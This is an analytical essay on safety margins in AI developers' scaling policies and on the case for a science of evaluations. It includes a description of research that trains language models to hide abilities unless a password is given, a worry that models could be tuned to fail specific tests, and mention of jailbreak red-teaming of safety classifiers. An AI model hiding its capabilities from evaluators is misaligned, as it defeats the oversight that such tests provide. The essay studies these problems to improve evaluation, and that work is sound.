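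METR (2024) followed in March of that year with an experiment that ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 computer and reasoning tasks, none chosen specifically to represent dangerous capabilities. The raw model, with a simple program that let it run commands, succeeded on 5 percent. After OpenAI's fine-tuning, the June 2023 version succeeded on 30 percent with an equally simple program, an improvement about as large as the one from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then added better tools and prompts and trained a second model to choose among eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the success rate only to 38 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant.

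This is partly good news for margins. A developer that tests a raw model will miss most of what it can do, but once someone has competently fine-tuned the model to act as an agent, the next team may not improve its performance much further. METR thought the true gap could be larger, because it couldn't fine-tune GPT-4 with full access to the weights and left many obvious techniques untried. The gap could also be smaller, because METR favoured tasks likely to show differences between these agents and spent only a day or two improving the raw model's prompts.

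An average over many tasks can also hide a large gain on one of them. Project Naptime's 66-point gain on buffer overflows came from tools and procedures made for that work. A developer that had based its cyber margin on METR's eight-point average would have set it far too small.

These figures describe models from 2023 and earlier, and companies were slow to find a better basis for their margins. In May 2025, Anthropic was still measuring improvements in elicitation by calendar time because it had no metric for them, and it said their future effect was very difficult to estimate.

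### What Anthropic changed in 2024

Anthropic replaced the protocol in October 2024. The 2025 text keeps the new design and has no sixfold buffer. Instead, models must be "sufficiently far below" the thresholds, and the company must make a positive case that they are.

Anthropic first checks whether a model is notably more capable than the last one it fully tested. A model qualifies if its effective compute on relevant tests is at least four times higher, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation have accumulated. If neither is true, the policy requires no further tests, though the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, can still order them. If either is true, Anthropic assesses whether the model is unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances" in widely accessible techniques. In a footnote, Anthropic says this assessment includes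 headroom for the possibility that, in the months after the test, someone steals the model or modifies it through Anthropic's own fine-tuning service.

If Anthropic can't show that a model is far enough below the threshold, it acts as though the model has passed it. The margin therefore depends on the quality of the evidence. A fixed buffer triggers at the same score whether the test is noisy or precise. Under Anthropic's rule, a noisy test should make it harder to show that the model is far enough away, so the safeguards should arrive earlier. Anthropic expected a substantial period in which it could neither show that models were close to a threshold nor rule out the risk.

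Another footnote addresses the problem in the earlier arithmetic. If a model is barely below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer may limit the next increase in effective compute to less than fourfold until the safeguards are ready. Smaller increases near the threshold are a sensible alternative to a wider buffer everywhere, but the officer does not have to require them.

The new design gives outsiders less to check. They can ask whether a buffer is really sixfold, even if the answer is hard to find, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision about what is "sufficiently far" from the threshold. Anderson-Samways and colleagues had already found the 2023 misuse thresholds too vague to verify, because experts could easily disagree about what counted as a significant increase in risk. The 2024 design added a second judgement, about distance from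 the threshold.

Critics also questioned the longer interval between tests, which Anthropic had extended from three months to six. Anthropic explained that testing every three months had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical post on the revision, accepts six months for now. But it warns that when models are closer to being dangerous, a company might release a new version because tests within the last six months had put an earlier one outside the buffer. Testing the final model before release would be safer, but the post concedes that this would delay the release and encourage the company to rush the tests.

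A reply under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* gives a rare example of a margin working as intended. Anthropic had stated that it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. A member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team corrected this in the reply, saying that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. That distance was itself an estimate, though, and presumably came at least partly from the tests that had under-elicited the models.

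Anthropic has since changed its approach again. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, is organised around risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

### Early warnings at Google DeepMind and in the EU Code

Google DeepMind (2024) began with a design close to Anthropic's. It aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Each early-warning evaluation had a pass mark meant to show when a model might reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. Google DeepMind promised an "adequate safety buffer" but didn't say how large it would be. A sixfold buffer like Anthropic's would cover only the increase in compute between tests, with no room for better elicitation or measurement error, so an adequate buffer had to be larger.

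The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), keeps the early-warning evaluations but ties full assessments to releases and capability gains. The company assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, unless the release is low-risk, such as one to a few trusted testers. It assesses later versions if their capabilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case for safety. Reaching an "alert threshold" is meant to show that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. This threshold can draw on expert opinion as well as test scores. The framework still doesn't state the size of the buffer between the alert threshold and the critical level. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or adjust the alert threshold.

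Google DeepMind may also update the alert threshold after an alarm if it judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable if the threshold was set too low, but it also lets the company respond to an alarm by raising the threshold.

The 2026 version adds "tracked capability levels", which are set below the critical levels to capture significant risks. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as AI research and misalignment. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* is positive about this change but notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

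METR's 2024 protocol is more explicit about how to get from test scores to a decision. METR sorted tasks into levels by how long they take people, from a few minutes up to 256 hours, with the times quadrupling from one level to the next. Testers average the model's success rates within each level and add up the averages to get *L*. The model's "horizon" is 4ᴸ minutes. A model that always succeeds on the three easiest levels and never on the others has an *L* of 3 and a horizon of 64 minutes. The developer then adjusts the score for further scaling and elicitation before comparing it with the threshold.

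METR didn't feel able to defend a complete set of thresholds, but it offered one very conservative bound. If a model's horizon was below one hour, METR thought it unlikely that storing, using or releasing the model would create more than a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe. It thought the same of training a successor with up to four times the effective compute, so the bound already allowed for growth to the next model.

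In Europe, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models appears to call for safety margins without fixing their size, judging by METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code's safety chapter. In METR's wording, each margin must account for uncertainty about the source of the risk, including improvements after the test; the rigour of the assessment, including possible under-elicitation; and the effectiveness of the safeguards, which users may circumvent. Anthropic's 2023 buffer concerned only the model's capabilities, not the effectiveness of safeguards.

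The template also suggests light tests at trigger points, such as each doubling of effective compute, and forecasts of when the developer will reach the next risk tier. For biology, it bases the alarm on other companies' precautions. METR presumes that a model has crossed the threshold if it scores about as well on biology benchmarks as the models that led developers to strengthen their safeguards in 2025, unless later evidence shows otherwise.

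| Policy or template | When thorough tests take place | Size of the margin | Response to an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Every 4x effective compute and every three months | 6x effective compute | Activate the next safeguards, or pause and investigate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | After a 4x increase or six months of improvements | "Sufficiently far", judged case by case | Treat the model as past the threshold |
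| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Every 6x effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning | "Adequate", no figure | Make a response plan; hold back or test more precisely if safeguards aren't ready |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Before first external release and after material changes | No figure | Make a response plan, which may move the alert threshold |
| METR protocol, 2024 | Before steps such as scaling up or release | One-hour bound that allows for a 4x scale-up | Often pause and build better tests |
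| METR template for the EU Code, 2025 | Before release and after material changes | Set separately for each risk | Stop until safeguards make the risk acceptable |

### Whether compute is the right scale

A buffer measured in effective compute relies on dangerous capabilities growing in step with effective compute. In 2023 Anthropic tracked effective compute through general metrics such as a model's loss, which measures how well the model predicts unseen text. But loss on a broad set of text may be a poor predictor of whether a model can guide a novice through laboratory work.

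The results that Davidson and colleagues collected show that the same technique can be worth very different amounts of compute on different tasks. OpenAI's InstructGPT technique, which trains a model on human examples and preferences, was worth more than 3,900 times the compute for following instructions but nothing on many other language benchmarks. Fine-tuning on scientific papers was worth about 5 times the compute on one set of mathematics problems and, by the same method, 1,700 times on a harder set. Davidson and colleagues found some of these estimates implausibly high, which suggests that their simple formula for converting scores into compute is unreliable in those cases.

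Supporters of margins can reply that a rough compute scale is good enough for scheduling tests, because developers would use scores on relevant tasks to decide what to do. By 2025 Anthropic planned to track effective compute on data related to its thresholds, such as coding and science, though it called the measure an open research question. METR's horizon measures task performance directly instead of using compute, but METR had not verified that the score rises smoothly as models grow, and it conceded that the time a task takes a person is not a great measure of its difficulty for a model.

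This reply justifies keeping the testing interval but not the sixfold buffer. A developer can't know that a trigger is six times below a biological threshold in compute unless it knows how that particular capability grows.

### What early alarms cost

A wider margin means a company works longer under safeguards it doesn't yet need. At the hypothetical growth rate of tenfold a year, the alarm goes off about nine months before the threshold with a sixfold margin, and almost a year and a half before it with a 30-fold margin. If the alarm requires a pause, a competitor with a narrower margin can use that time to catch up.

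When an early test reached a level of concern, METR thought the developer should often pause and build more thorough tests rather than immediately pay for expensive safeguards against a danger that might not exist. Anthropic's 2023 policy likewise allowed for new tests after an overcautious alarm, defined as one that left a buffer larger than sixfold.

METR recognized that a company under intense pressure to continue would be designing the test that determines whether it may, and would have ample opportunity to build one that gives the result it wants. METR wanted independent experts and, where possible, the public to examine the new tests.

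Google DeepMind's tracked levels suggest a better answer. A model at one of these levels needs an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, but the company requires a supplemental safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe) only at the critical level. Smaller obligations at a lower level make an early alarm practical without anyone having to cancel it. They help a company less if the first safeguard it needs is expensive, such as security strong enough to stop capable thieves from stealing model weights.

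### Sizing a margin without knowing the error

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can choose the right margin without knowing how much the test may understate a model's capabilities. A sixfold buffer is ample if the test understates them by 20 percent but too small if it understates them by a factor of 10.

Developers can measure part of the error in an evaluation. METR found that results could vary a lot between runs, even with the same model and prompt, and its protocol requires confidence intervals. Suppose a developer needs to be 95 percent confident that a model is below a threshold. If the interval includes the threshold, the developer must either treat the model as above it or repeat the tasks until the whole interval falls below, correcting for having chosen when to stop. But repetition reduces only random error. If the testers lack the right tools, even a thousand runs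 won't measure the ability they meant to test.

METR's European template suggests basing the allowance for under-elicitation on how much more people later got out of earlier models. This is better than a guess, but past gains range from METR's eight points to Project Naptime's 66, and a future technique may not resemble either.

Other industries start from how much risk society will accept. Anderson-Samways and colleagues cite a survey in which maximum tolerances for accidents killing at least 1,000 people ranged from one in 10,000 to one in 10 billion a year, with "broadly acceptable" levels generally a hundred times lower. They tentatively propose placing ASL-4 in the range of maximum tolerances and ASL-3 a hundred times below it. This gives the distance between the two levels a clear meaning. But a company would still have to convert a test score into a probability of catastrophe, and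 an error in the test would make that probability wrong too.

A developer has reason to set its alarm below the threshold even if it doesn't know how large the margin should be. Whatever the test's error, lowering the alarm can only reduce the number of misses. But the developer can't promise that the margin is wide enough. If a company uses a sixfold margin and a critic wants a 60-fold one, they can't settle the disagreement without research that measures how much tests underestimate capabilities.

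## The case for a science of evaluations

In January 2024 Apollo Research, a start-up that tests AI models for deception and other dangerous abilities, called for a "science of evals", meaning research on the tests themselves, and gave commitments as a main reason. Companies' scaling policies already relied on evaluations, and future laws might tie risk thresholds to particular tests. A company that couldn't release a model because of a test result might even challenge the decision in court. Apollo had a stake in the matter, since evaluations are its business.

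In court, the company's lawyers could ask whether another team would have got the same score, and whether the score had much to do with the danger named in the law. Apollo thought current evaluations would not withstand this scrutiny. Voluntary commitments rarely end up in court, but someone inside the company still has to tell its executives to delay a product, and the executives can ask the same questions.

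### What a threshold needs from a test

Apollo wanted the new science to answer two questions: "Are we measuring the right quantity?" and "To what extent can we trust our results?"

Psychologists call the first question construct validity. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) gives an example of how it can fail. Some of Anthropic's models scored zero on a test for social bias, where zero means no bias. Then a colleague who had helped develop the test asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, and they weren't. A model that refuses to answer the questions on a biology test looks harmless in the same way.

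If evaluators could show that a test measures the right thing, a company could define its threshold as a score on that test, as Anthropic tried to do for autonomy in 2023. Outsiders could then check the result without arguing about what it meant.

The second question is whether the result is reliable, or would change if the evaluators reworded the prompts, ran the test again or used a different elicitation method. Apollo hoped that evaluators would eventually be able to report that a model is above a threshold with a p-value below 0.00001. This means that if the model were at or below the threshold, a score that high would occur less than once in 100,000 tests. A commitment could then include a required level of confidence, and a developer could set its margin according to the test's known error.

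### The evidence from 2023

Apollo's evidence came mostly from ordinary benchmarks and showed how much a score could depend on choices unrelated to the model. In the most dramatic example, from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed the formatting of prompts without changing their meaning, and accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points.

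That was the largest difference they found with LLaMA-2-13B, a small open model, when the prompt included a few worked examples. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions were still sensitive to formatting. How well a format worked for one model was only weakly related to how well it worked for another, so giving every model the same prompt doesn't make a comparison fair.

Anthropic had found a smaller effect on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Relabelling the options from (A) to (1), or adding a space before each answer, could change accuracy by about 5 points, which could easily determine whether a model near a threshold is judged to have crossed it.

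The choice of prompting method could even reverse a ranking. *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on its new models, compared Gemini Ultra with OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU in three ways:

| How the model chose its answer | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Its single most likely answer | 84.2% | 84.0% |
| The most common answer among 32 attempts | 87.3% | 85.0% |
| The most common answer if enough attempts agreed, otherwise the single most likely one | 87.3% | 90.0% |

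Google introduced the third method in the same report and tuned the required level of agreement separately for each model. GPT-4 was ahead with the second method, and Gemini Ultra was ahead with the third. Days later, Microsoft published another prompting technique that put GPT-4 narrowly ahead again.

One reader objected that much of this evidence was only about prompting, and that moderate fine-tuning on similar questions would probably remove most of the sensitivity in a capability test. Hubinger's preferred method uses this kind of fine-tuning. This is a good objection to the 76-point figure, but outside evaluators often can't fine-tune a model, and their results have continued to depend on how they run the test. *In Case You Missed It* (2024) reports differences of up to 35 percent on a science test, depending on whether the model saw all the answer options together or judged each separately.

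A more recent case is closer to the problem of dangerous capabilities. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, refuses some scientific questions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI tested it on graduate-level science questions and used an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer any it refused. The combined score was 93 percent. When Vals AI counted refusals as wrong answers, the score fell to about 56 percent. Neither figure measures what Fable 5 could do, because the first includes another model's answers and the second counts the questions Fable 5 refused as ones it couldn't answer.

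### Why a maximum is harder to establish than an average

Statisticians know how to estimate an average. Suppose a model answers about half of 1,000 questions correctly. The choice of questions alone gives the score a standard error of about 1.6 points. If changes of format also move the score with a standard deviation of 5 points, which is an invented figure, the standard error for a test in one format is

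√(1.6² + 5²) ≈ 5.2 points.

If the evaluators ask every question in ten formats and average the results, it falls to

√(1.6² + 5²/10) ≈ 2.2 points.

Apollo Research recommended this kind of averaging in a submission to NIST, the US standards agency.

Commitments against misuse need an estimate of the highest score a model can reach, and averaging across prompt formats doesn't provide one. If nine formats produce a score of 50 percent and the tenth produces 80, the average is 53, but an attacker will use the tenth. Evaluators can report the best score they found, but they can't calculate a standard error that accounts for prompts nobody has thought of yet. Apollo Research pointed out that new prompting techniques had repeatedly raised the best known scores.

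The same difficulty limits statistical guarantees. Apollo wanted evaluators to be able to say, for example, that a bad outcome is less likely than 1 in 10,000 under normal use. If an evaluator sees no bad outcomes in *n* independent trials, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence, so that guarantee would take some 30,000 clean trials. Automated testing could produce that many, but the guarantee would cover only prompts like the ones in the sample, and an attacker chooses prompts because they are unusual.

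Apollo compared AI testing unfavourably with aircraft testing, but testing AI is harder than the comparison suggests. Aircraft engineers mainly have to show that a plane performs well enough under specified conditions, whereas evaluators have to show that a model won't do something under whatever conditions its users create. Airlines also keep a plane within the conditions it was tested for.

Apollo suggested making the problem more manageable by measuring how much computation the best known method needs to bring out a behaviour. A threshold could then require that eliciting a capability take more computation than a plausible attacker could use. This replaces an unlimited search with a limited one, but the estimate holds only until someone finds a more efficient method.

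### Later calls and their reasons

Anthropic had called for this research before Apollo did. In October 2023, two weeks after its scaling policy took effect, it asked governments to fund the work and advised them to pay for one good evaluation rather than ten poor ones. The reason it gave was that AI governance in general depends on evaluation. It mentioned the scaling policy only as one of its own uses for tests.

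One requirement for METR's March 2024 protocol was that it "be appropriate for commitments". Developers had to be able to specify it in advance and apply it mostly objectively, and outsiders had to be able to audit the result. METR (2024) also published guidelines for elicitation, with the more general aim of measuring risk accurately. One concern was that a developer might have adjusted a model to fail a test's particular tasks while leaving most of its underlying ability intact. Active elicitation makes this harder to conceal.

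In November 2024, Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* returned to these commitments and described the missing tests more specifically. It warned that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with the EU's AI Act, sometimes called for tests that didn't yet exist. Existing tests covered only a few of the ways a model could cause harm, and Apollo compared them to spot checks. Eli and Joel's proposal, *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, also suggested that its planned research on improvements to finished models could inform scaling policies.

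Governments' interest in evaluations extends beyond if-then commitments. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe advanced models are. Its work still bears on those commitments. UK AISI's July 2025 paper, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, says that better elicitation improves confidence in claims about risk thresholds.

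Academics have mostly called for a science of evaluations for other reasons. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) points to the widespread use of AI and warns of a growing crisis of public confidence in it. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, from Oxford's computer science department, starts with a medical imaging project whose organisers kept finding loopholes in their own scoring. For instance, a rule that penalised only false alarms would have given a perfect score to a program that never reported a tumour.

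By 2026 even the governments' joint project, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), gave a different reason. Its *Best Practice* (2026) says the aim is to build trust and support confident adoption of AI. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan and the European Union.

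The reason for evaluating a model affects which methods get attention. A business choosing a model for customer service mostly wants to know how it will typically perform. The network's guidance covers automated tests with existing question sets but leaves out tests of AI agents, studies of how much a model helps people, and the interpretation of results. Thresholds for autonomy and biological weapons depend heavily on all three. The network refers readers to other publications for the first two and may cover them itself later.

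### What researchers had delivered by late 2026

Error estimates have improved the most. In 2025 UK AISI released a statistical framework for evaluations with several layers, such as repeated runs of tasks from different groups. Its *Science of Evaluations* page also lists a method for checking how reliably AI models grade other models' answers. NAAIMES now tells evaluators to report confidence intervals or similar measures, run each question several times and calculate in advance how many questions they need.

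Part of Apollo's prediction about law has also come true. As NAAIMES notes, the EU's Code of Practice requires evidence that evaluation results are reproducible and valid both within the test and outside it. Evaluators who can't estimate their error would struggle to provide this evidence.

Elicitation has gone from individual craft to written procedure. The central idea in the 2024 guidelines from METR is to sort a model's failures by how easily someone could fix them:

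- Spurious failures have little to do with ability. A bug may cut off the instructions, for example, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds. Evaluators fix these even during the final test, or count the run as a success.
- Real failures have no obvious remedy, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea. Evaluators try to reduce them on practice tasks but don't correct them in the final test.
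- Trade-offs are failures that evaluators can fix for one kind of task at the risk of harming performance on another. A model that checks every step may run out of time on long tasks but do well on short ones.

A third party can read the records of failed runs and check how the evaluators classified them. The evaluators also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally another team later tries to prove them wrong. This gives outsiders evidence to inspect when a company says it tried hard enough to get the model's best performance. But METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way, and described its recommendations as "reasoned guesses".

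Careless elicitation can also exaggerate a model's ability. Suppose evaluators try 20 equally good prompts on the same 100 questions, and each score has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the best prompt will score about 9 points too high by luck alone. NAAIMES calls tuning a test on the questions used for the final result one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends three separate sets: a handful of questions for exploration, about 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and the other 20 to 30 percent for a final test that evaluators don't look at beforehand.

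These procedures don't show how often elicitation fails to find an ability that a model has. To measure that, researchers need models whose abilities they already know. *The Elicitation Game*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025, describes how to make such models.

The researchers trained language models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. They could confirm the ability by supplying the password, then leave the password out and see which techniques recovered the hidden performance. Fine-tuning worked best. Putting worked examples in the prompt and writing the beginning of the model's answer both worked reasonably well. Activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs, was ineffective.

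A company could use such a result by refusing to accept a negative test result unless the evaluators had fine-tuned the model, and by checking their whole procedure on a model with a known hidden ability. METR had suggested a similar check in 2024. But these models failed because someone had trained them to, whereas GPT-4 Turbo at first failed to exploit software flaws because it lacked suitable tools. A technique that unlocks a password-protected ability won't necessarily reveal what a model could do with better tools.

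Researchers have made less progress in validating proxy tasks. METR conceded that the tasks in its autonomy tests were not closely tied to particular threats and measured something more like general professional skill in engineering and research. The tasks can also be faulty. Developers often used SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real programming problems, as a stand-in for autonomy or the ability to do AI research. Apollo Research recounts that many of the problems turned out to be unclear or impossible to solve, and that skilled engineers had to check them by hand to produce a reliable version.

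In 2026 METR was still examining its main measure, the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists notes on the measure's limitations, a correction to a modelling error, and research into how the software around a model changes the result. METR was also studying how success on benchmarks translates into real-world effects. Thresholds depend on that link, but it is much harder to find for weapons than for programming, because nobody can compare the test with the real task.

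Researchers have become better at predicting model performance mainly on ordinary benchmarks. Apollo Research's *An opinionated evals reading list* highlights a 2024 paper by Ruan and colleagues on "observational scaling laws". They found that a few underlying factors account for much of the variation in models' scores on many benchmarks, and used those factors to predict how larger models in the same family would perform. One of Apollo's evaluators called it the most exciting paper on the science of evals so far. If the method worked for dangerous capabilities, a developer could forecast when its next model would reach a threshold, with an error estimate. But the forecast could fail for a new training method or a different model family, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

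### Did the call reinvent existing work?

Apollo described evaluation as a young field that would mature as aviation did, from exploration through shared norms to formal standards suitable for use in law. Some specialists in AI evaluation welcomed the proposal but thought it neglected what their field and others already knew. The *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024) supported the overall message and added comments on "culture, history, and reinventing the wheel".

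Burden (2024) made a fuller version of the complaint in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*. Psychologists and other cognitive scientists have spent more than a century working out how to measure abilities they can't observe directly, and AI evaluators have used only a fraction of those methods. Burden wanted evaluations to predict what a system will do in new situations. A percentage score can't do that on its own, because a model that gets 80 percent on a test may be good or may just have been given easy questions.

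Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, addresses this problem. It assigns each question a difficulty, estimates how a subject's chance of success falls as difficulty rises, and reports the level at which the subject can routinely succeed. A threshold defined this way wouldn't move whenever someone changed the mix of easy and hard questions. METR's 2024 horizon score, based on how long tasks take people, is broadly similar.

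Burden also explains why evaluators can't simply adopt the older tests. Raven's matrices, in which people complete patterns of symbols, are a good indicator of reasoning ability in humans, but computer programs that aren't generally intelligent have beaten most people at them since the 1990s. Psychologists also usually estimate a question's difficulty from how many people get it wrong. AI models are few and constantly changing, so difficulty estimates based on them may not last.

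The criticism is fair about methods, but Apollo had not ignored other fields completely. It cited earlier work on algorithmic auditing and suggested learning from the strict standards of evidence in physics. In 2025 the British institute published a critique of tests for AI "scheming" that drew on the history of attempts to teach language to apes. Mayne, in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, summarises its advice that researchers should define the concept, include control conditions, and avoid relying on anecdotes or exaggerating the findings. He thought these recommendations were hard to dispute.

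### Was the scope too loose?

Apollo used "evals" to mean both tests of what a model can do and tests of what it tends to do. One reader suggested that a call for a science of capability evaluations would have been clearer. Apollo admitted that it found the idea hard to define, but replied that people need a reason to trust a result whatever kind of test produced it.

Burden, by contrast, thought that AI safety evaluators paid too much attention to dangerous capabilities and to finding individual bad behaviours, and might miss harm from systems that perform badly at ordinary work such as medical care. That is a good reason to want a broad science of AI evaluation. But the narrower version is more useful for if-then commitments, because a company can't use research on a model's typical behaviour to decide how wide its margin should be.

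### Can the research keep up?

A small team can need several months to develop one good set of evaluations, according to Apollo Research, and running the tests may be only about a tenth of the work. More capable models also need longer and more complicated tests. When METR examined OpenAI's o1 models in 2024, ten days of access was not enough to resolve spurious failures, and METR couldn't confidently set an upper limit on the models' capabilities. When Anthropic rewrote its policy two years later, it still judged the science of evaluations too immature to give decisive answers.

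Methods can outlast the tests built with them. A set of biology questions becomes useless once every model passes it, but evaluators can use the same techniques to calculate errors, hold back questions or check their elicitation on the next model. This is a reason to fund methods as well as new benchmarks.

The research could be useful even if it fails. A commenter in *Development and interpretation of evals is complicated*, a discussion of Apollo's second essay, hoped for either a working forecast of catastrophic risk or strong evidence that no reliable forecast is possible. Such evidence would be a reason to develop AI more cautiously. Companies would still have to decide what to do with their current models, and Apollo Research expected them to use whatever tests they had at the time.

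## The case that imperfect evaluations are enough to begin with

The people who promoted if-then commitments in 2023 knew the tests were poor and wanted companies to start using them anyway. They expected the tests to improve once real decisions depended on them. They also thought a rough commitment could win support from people who disagreed about how dangerous AI was.

### A first version to improve on

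*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) compared the commitments to a minimum viable product, the software industry's term for a first version just good enough to try out. Karnofsky disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse, who was Anthropic's president.

Karnofsky's argument starts from how other industries manage risk. The American nuclear regulator can quantify the risk of reactor accidents because it studies only those that damage the core and release radioactivity. Nobody can do the same for AI and weapons. In 2024 there were no dangerous models to study, no past incidents or accident statistics, and good evidence might not be available until dangerous models existed. He thought mature risk management could take decades, as it had elsewhere, so insisting on rigorous commitments would probably mean having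 no commitments for a long time.

He asked critics to pay less attention to rigour and more to how often companies revised their policies and whether they resolved the open questions they had listed. Companies weren't doing especially well by that standard either, since he counted few public revisions by the end of 2024 and many companies had no policy to revise.

A year earlier, METR had said it hoped that several developers would adopt policies within months, that outsiders would compare and criticise them, and that the companies would work out the details by running the tests. Regulators could then borrow the practices that worked and hire the people who had carried them out. In his Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky added that a commitment gives test designers the definite goal of finding out whether a model is close to the threshold. On this view, commitments create the demand for good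 evaluations, so it makes little sense to wait for good evaluations before making commitments.

One weakness of the comparison with software is that customers soon complain about a bad product, but a company that wrongly clears a dangerous model may hear nothing until someone misuses it. False alarms annoy staff and customers straight away. A company will therefore learn much more about excessive caution than about missed dangers, and its revisions may drift towards looser rules. Karnofsky noted that Anthropic had made many of its 2024 changes to gain flexibility. Revision is also slower than the comparison suggests. Karnofsky began pushing for the third version of Anthropic's policy in February 2025, and the company released it a year later.

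### A condition that opponents can share

In 2023, Karnofsky himself preferred a global pause on general improvements in AI, backed by regulation. In *We're not ready* (October 2023), he put the risk of misaligned AI running the world, or something similar, at 10 to 90 percent if companies developed advanced AI soon and on their current path. He knew many people disagreed. Some found such risks far-fetched, some expected safety research to keep up, and others cared more about the United States staying ahead of its rivals.

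All of them could still agree that a company should stop under certain conditions. Karnofsky thought the most valuable step was to establish that anyone needed to prepare for a pause at all, because people could revise the conditions later. If he was right, even a crude test is useful, because much of the benefit comes from the agreement itself.

Hubinger gave political reasons in *RSPs are pauses done right*. He argued that companies give up possible future income more easily than present income, so they will accept strict rules for models they haven't built. He also argued that governments can more easily regulate a reckless minority once most companies have committed to a standard. Where no adequate test existed, he wanted policies to say so explicitly. A policy would state that nobody yet knew how to show that a model capable of taking over was safe, and the company would stop scaling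 if that was still true when such a model came within reach.

A commenter under Hubinger's post feared that policymakers would get too favourable an impression. The commenter wrote that a good policy would name specific tests and give evidence that they would exist and work, but that the actual policies contained vague promises and no strong evidence that the tests would be ready in time.

People who agree on a condition can also disagree about whether a model has met it. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act. By February 2026 it had found its thresholds far more ambiguous than expected, and its uncertainty about whether models had reached them weakened its case to others.

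### How rough the test can be

A threshold that triggers early can make up for a rough evaluation. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (October 2023), Paul Christiano, whom METR credited with much of the thinking behind scaling policies, called Anthropic's evaluations "extremely rough and preliminary". He still put the chance that the company's ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at "well over 90%".

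Christiano also thought that a very good policy, effectively implemented, might cut the risk tenfold. To do that, the trigger and the safeguards together would have to prevent 90 percent of the expected harm. If the trigger works in 95 percent of cases, the safeguards must prevent about 95 percent of the harm in those cases, and if it works in only 90 percent, they must prevent all of it. A tenfold reduction therefore requires a more reliable test than the word "rough" suggests.

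His figures were personal judgements, and he didn't think a tenfold reduction was enough. He thought people could reasonably object to calling a company "responsible" if it still imposed a 1 percent risk of extinction, and he worried that the name "responsible scaling" might create a false sense of security.

### A promise that must bind and a goal that drives work

Looking back in February 2026, Karnofsky listed three goals he had had for scaling policies:

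1. To make developers work on safeguards with urgency and focus.
2. To try out practices that regulators could later adopt.
3. To build agreement about the risks and what to do about them.

A substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. He had expected the first goal to be met even without ironclad commitments, because a company would be embarrassed to miss a standard it had publicly associated with safety.

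A promise to pause protects the public only if the company keeps it when pausing is expensive, whereas a goal only has to change what people work on, which can happen long before a model reaches the threshold. In a statement that Karnofsky quoted in 2024, Anthropic said its security, red-teaming and other teams had already had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3. If a company starts hiring two years ahead, a test that is wrong by a few months does little harm to its preparations.

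Karnofsky concluded that this works best when the goal is ambitious but achievable. Anthropic's next security level, as people generally understood it, would have required protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of needing this within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do so in that time without pausing development or something close to it. The urgency of the ASL-3 work disappeared. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement didn't apply soon.

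Even an achievable goal can misdirect effort. Under ASL-3, Anthropic hired more security staff and worked hard to limit how much data could leave its systems, which makes large files of weights harder to steal. Karnofsky worried that the company had neglected many smaller improvements that would protect against a wider range of attacks.

### The classifiers

Anthropic's best example of a safeguard produced by its policy is a set of classifiers. These are separate AI models that check users' requests and the main model's answers, and block dangerous content about chemical and biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes how Anthropic trained them on artificially generated examples and invited outsiders to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions.

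According to Karnofsky, researchers gave this work priority largely because the policy pressed them to prevent jailbreaks. Besides inventing the classifiers, the company had to fit them into its products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose legitimate requests the classifiers blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure partners selling the models used the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities and disagreed about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a common goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer followed decisions across the company. Karnofsky was still unsure whether the result had been worth the effort.

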